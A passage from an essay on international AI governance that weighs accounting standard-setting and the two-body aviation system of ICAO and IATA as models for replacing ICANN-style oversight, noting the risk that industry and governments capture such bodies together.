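The feature of accounting standard-setting most worth copying for AI is a small, full-time board of people who have left the industry. ICANN has nothing like it, since its policy groups consist of volunteers, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Accounting's record moderately supports adopting such a board, though the evidence would be stronger if the accounting board had resisted the banks in 2008.

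### Aviation: two bodies instead of one

In the December 2024 message that Cohen was answering, Leibovitch proposed replacing ICANN with something like the system for air travel. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards through governments, while the International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents airlines. Both take expert advice. Leibovitch argues that they keep each other in check, so neither governments nor companies capture the whole system, and that they work even between hostile countries.

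A pair of bodies would avoid ICANN's habit of bargaining over public and commercial questions together, and would make clear which decisions belong to governments. But Leibovitch offers no safety figures, and flying could have become safer because of better aircraft, national regulators and accident investigators. National authorities, not ICAO, certify aircraft. ICAO's members also have a strong reason to cooperate, because a plane that leaves one country usually has to land in another, whereas an AI developer can sell a model at home without any international agreement.

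Separating industry and government into two bodies creates a check only when their interests differ. For about three decades after the Second World War, airlines agreed on most international fares at IATA's conferences, and governments approved them. Many of those governments owned airlines, so passengers had few defenders on either side. Something similar could happen in AI if a government wanted its developers to beat foreign rivals and the developers wanted fewer tests. A two-body arrangement for AI would therefore need a third party that gains nothing from faster releases and has some power of its own, such as the public advocate with a right to appeal.
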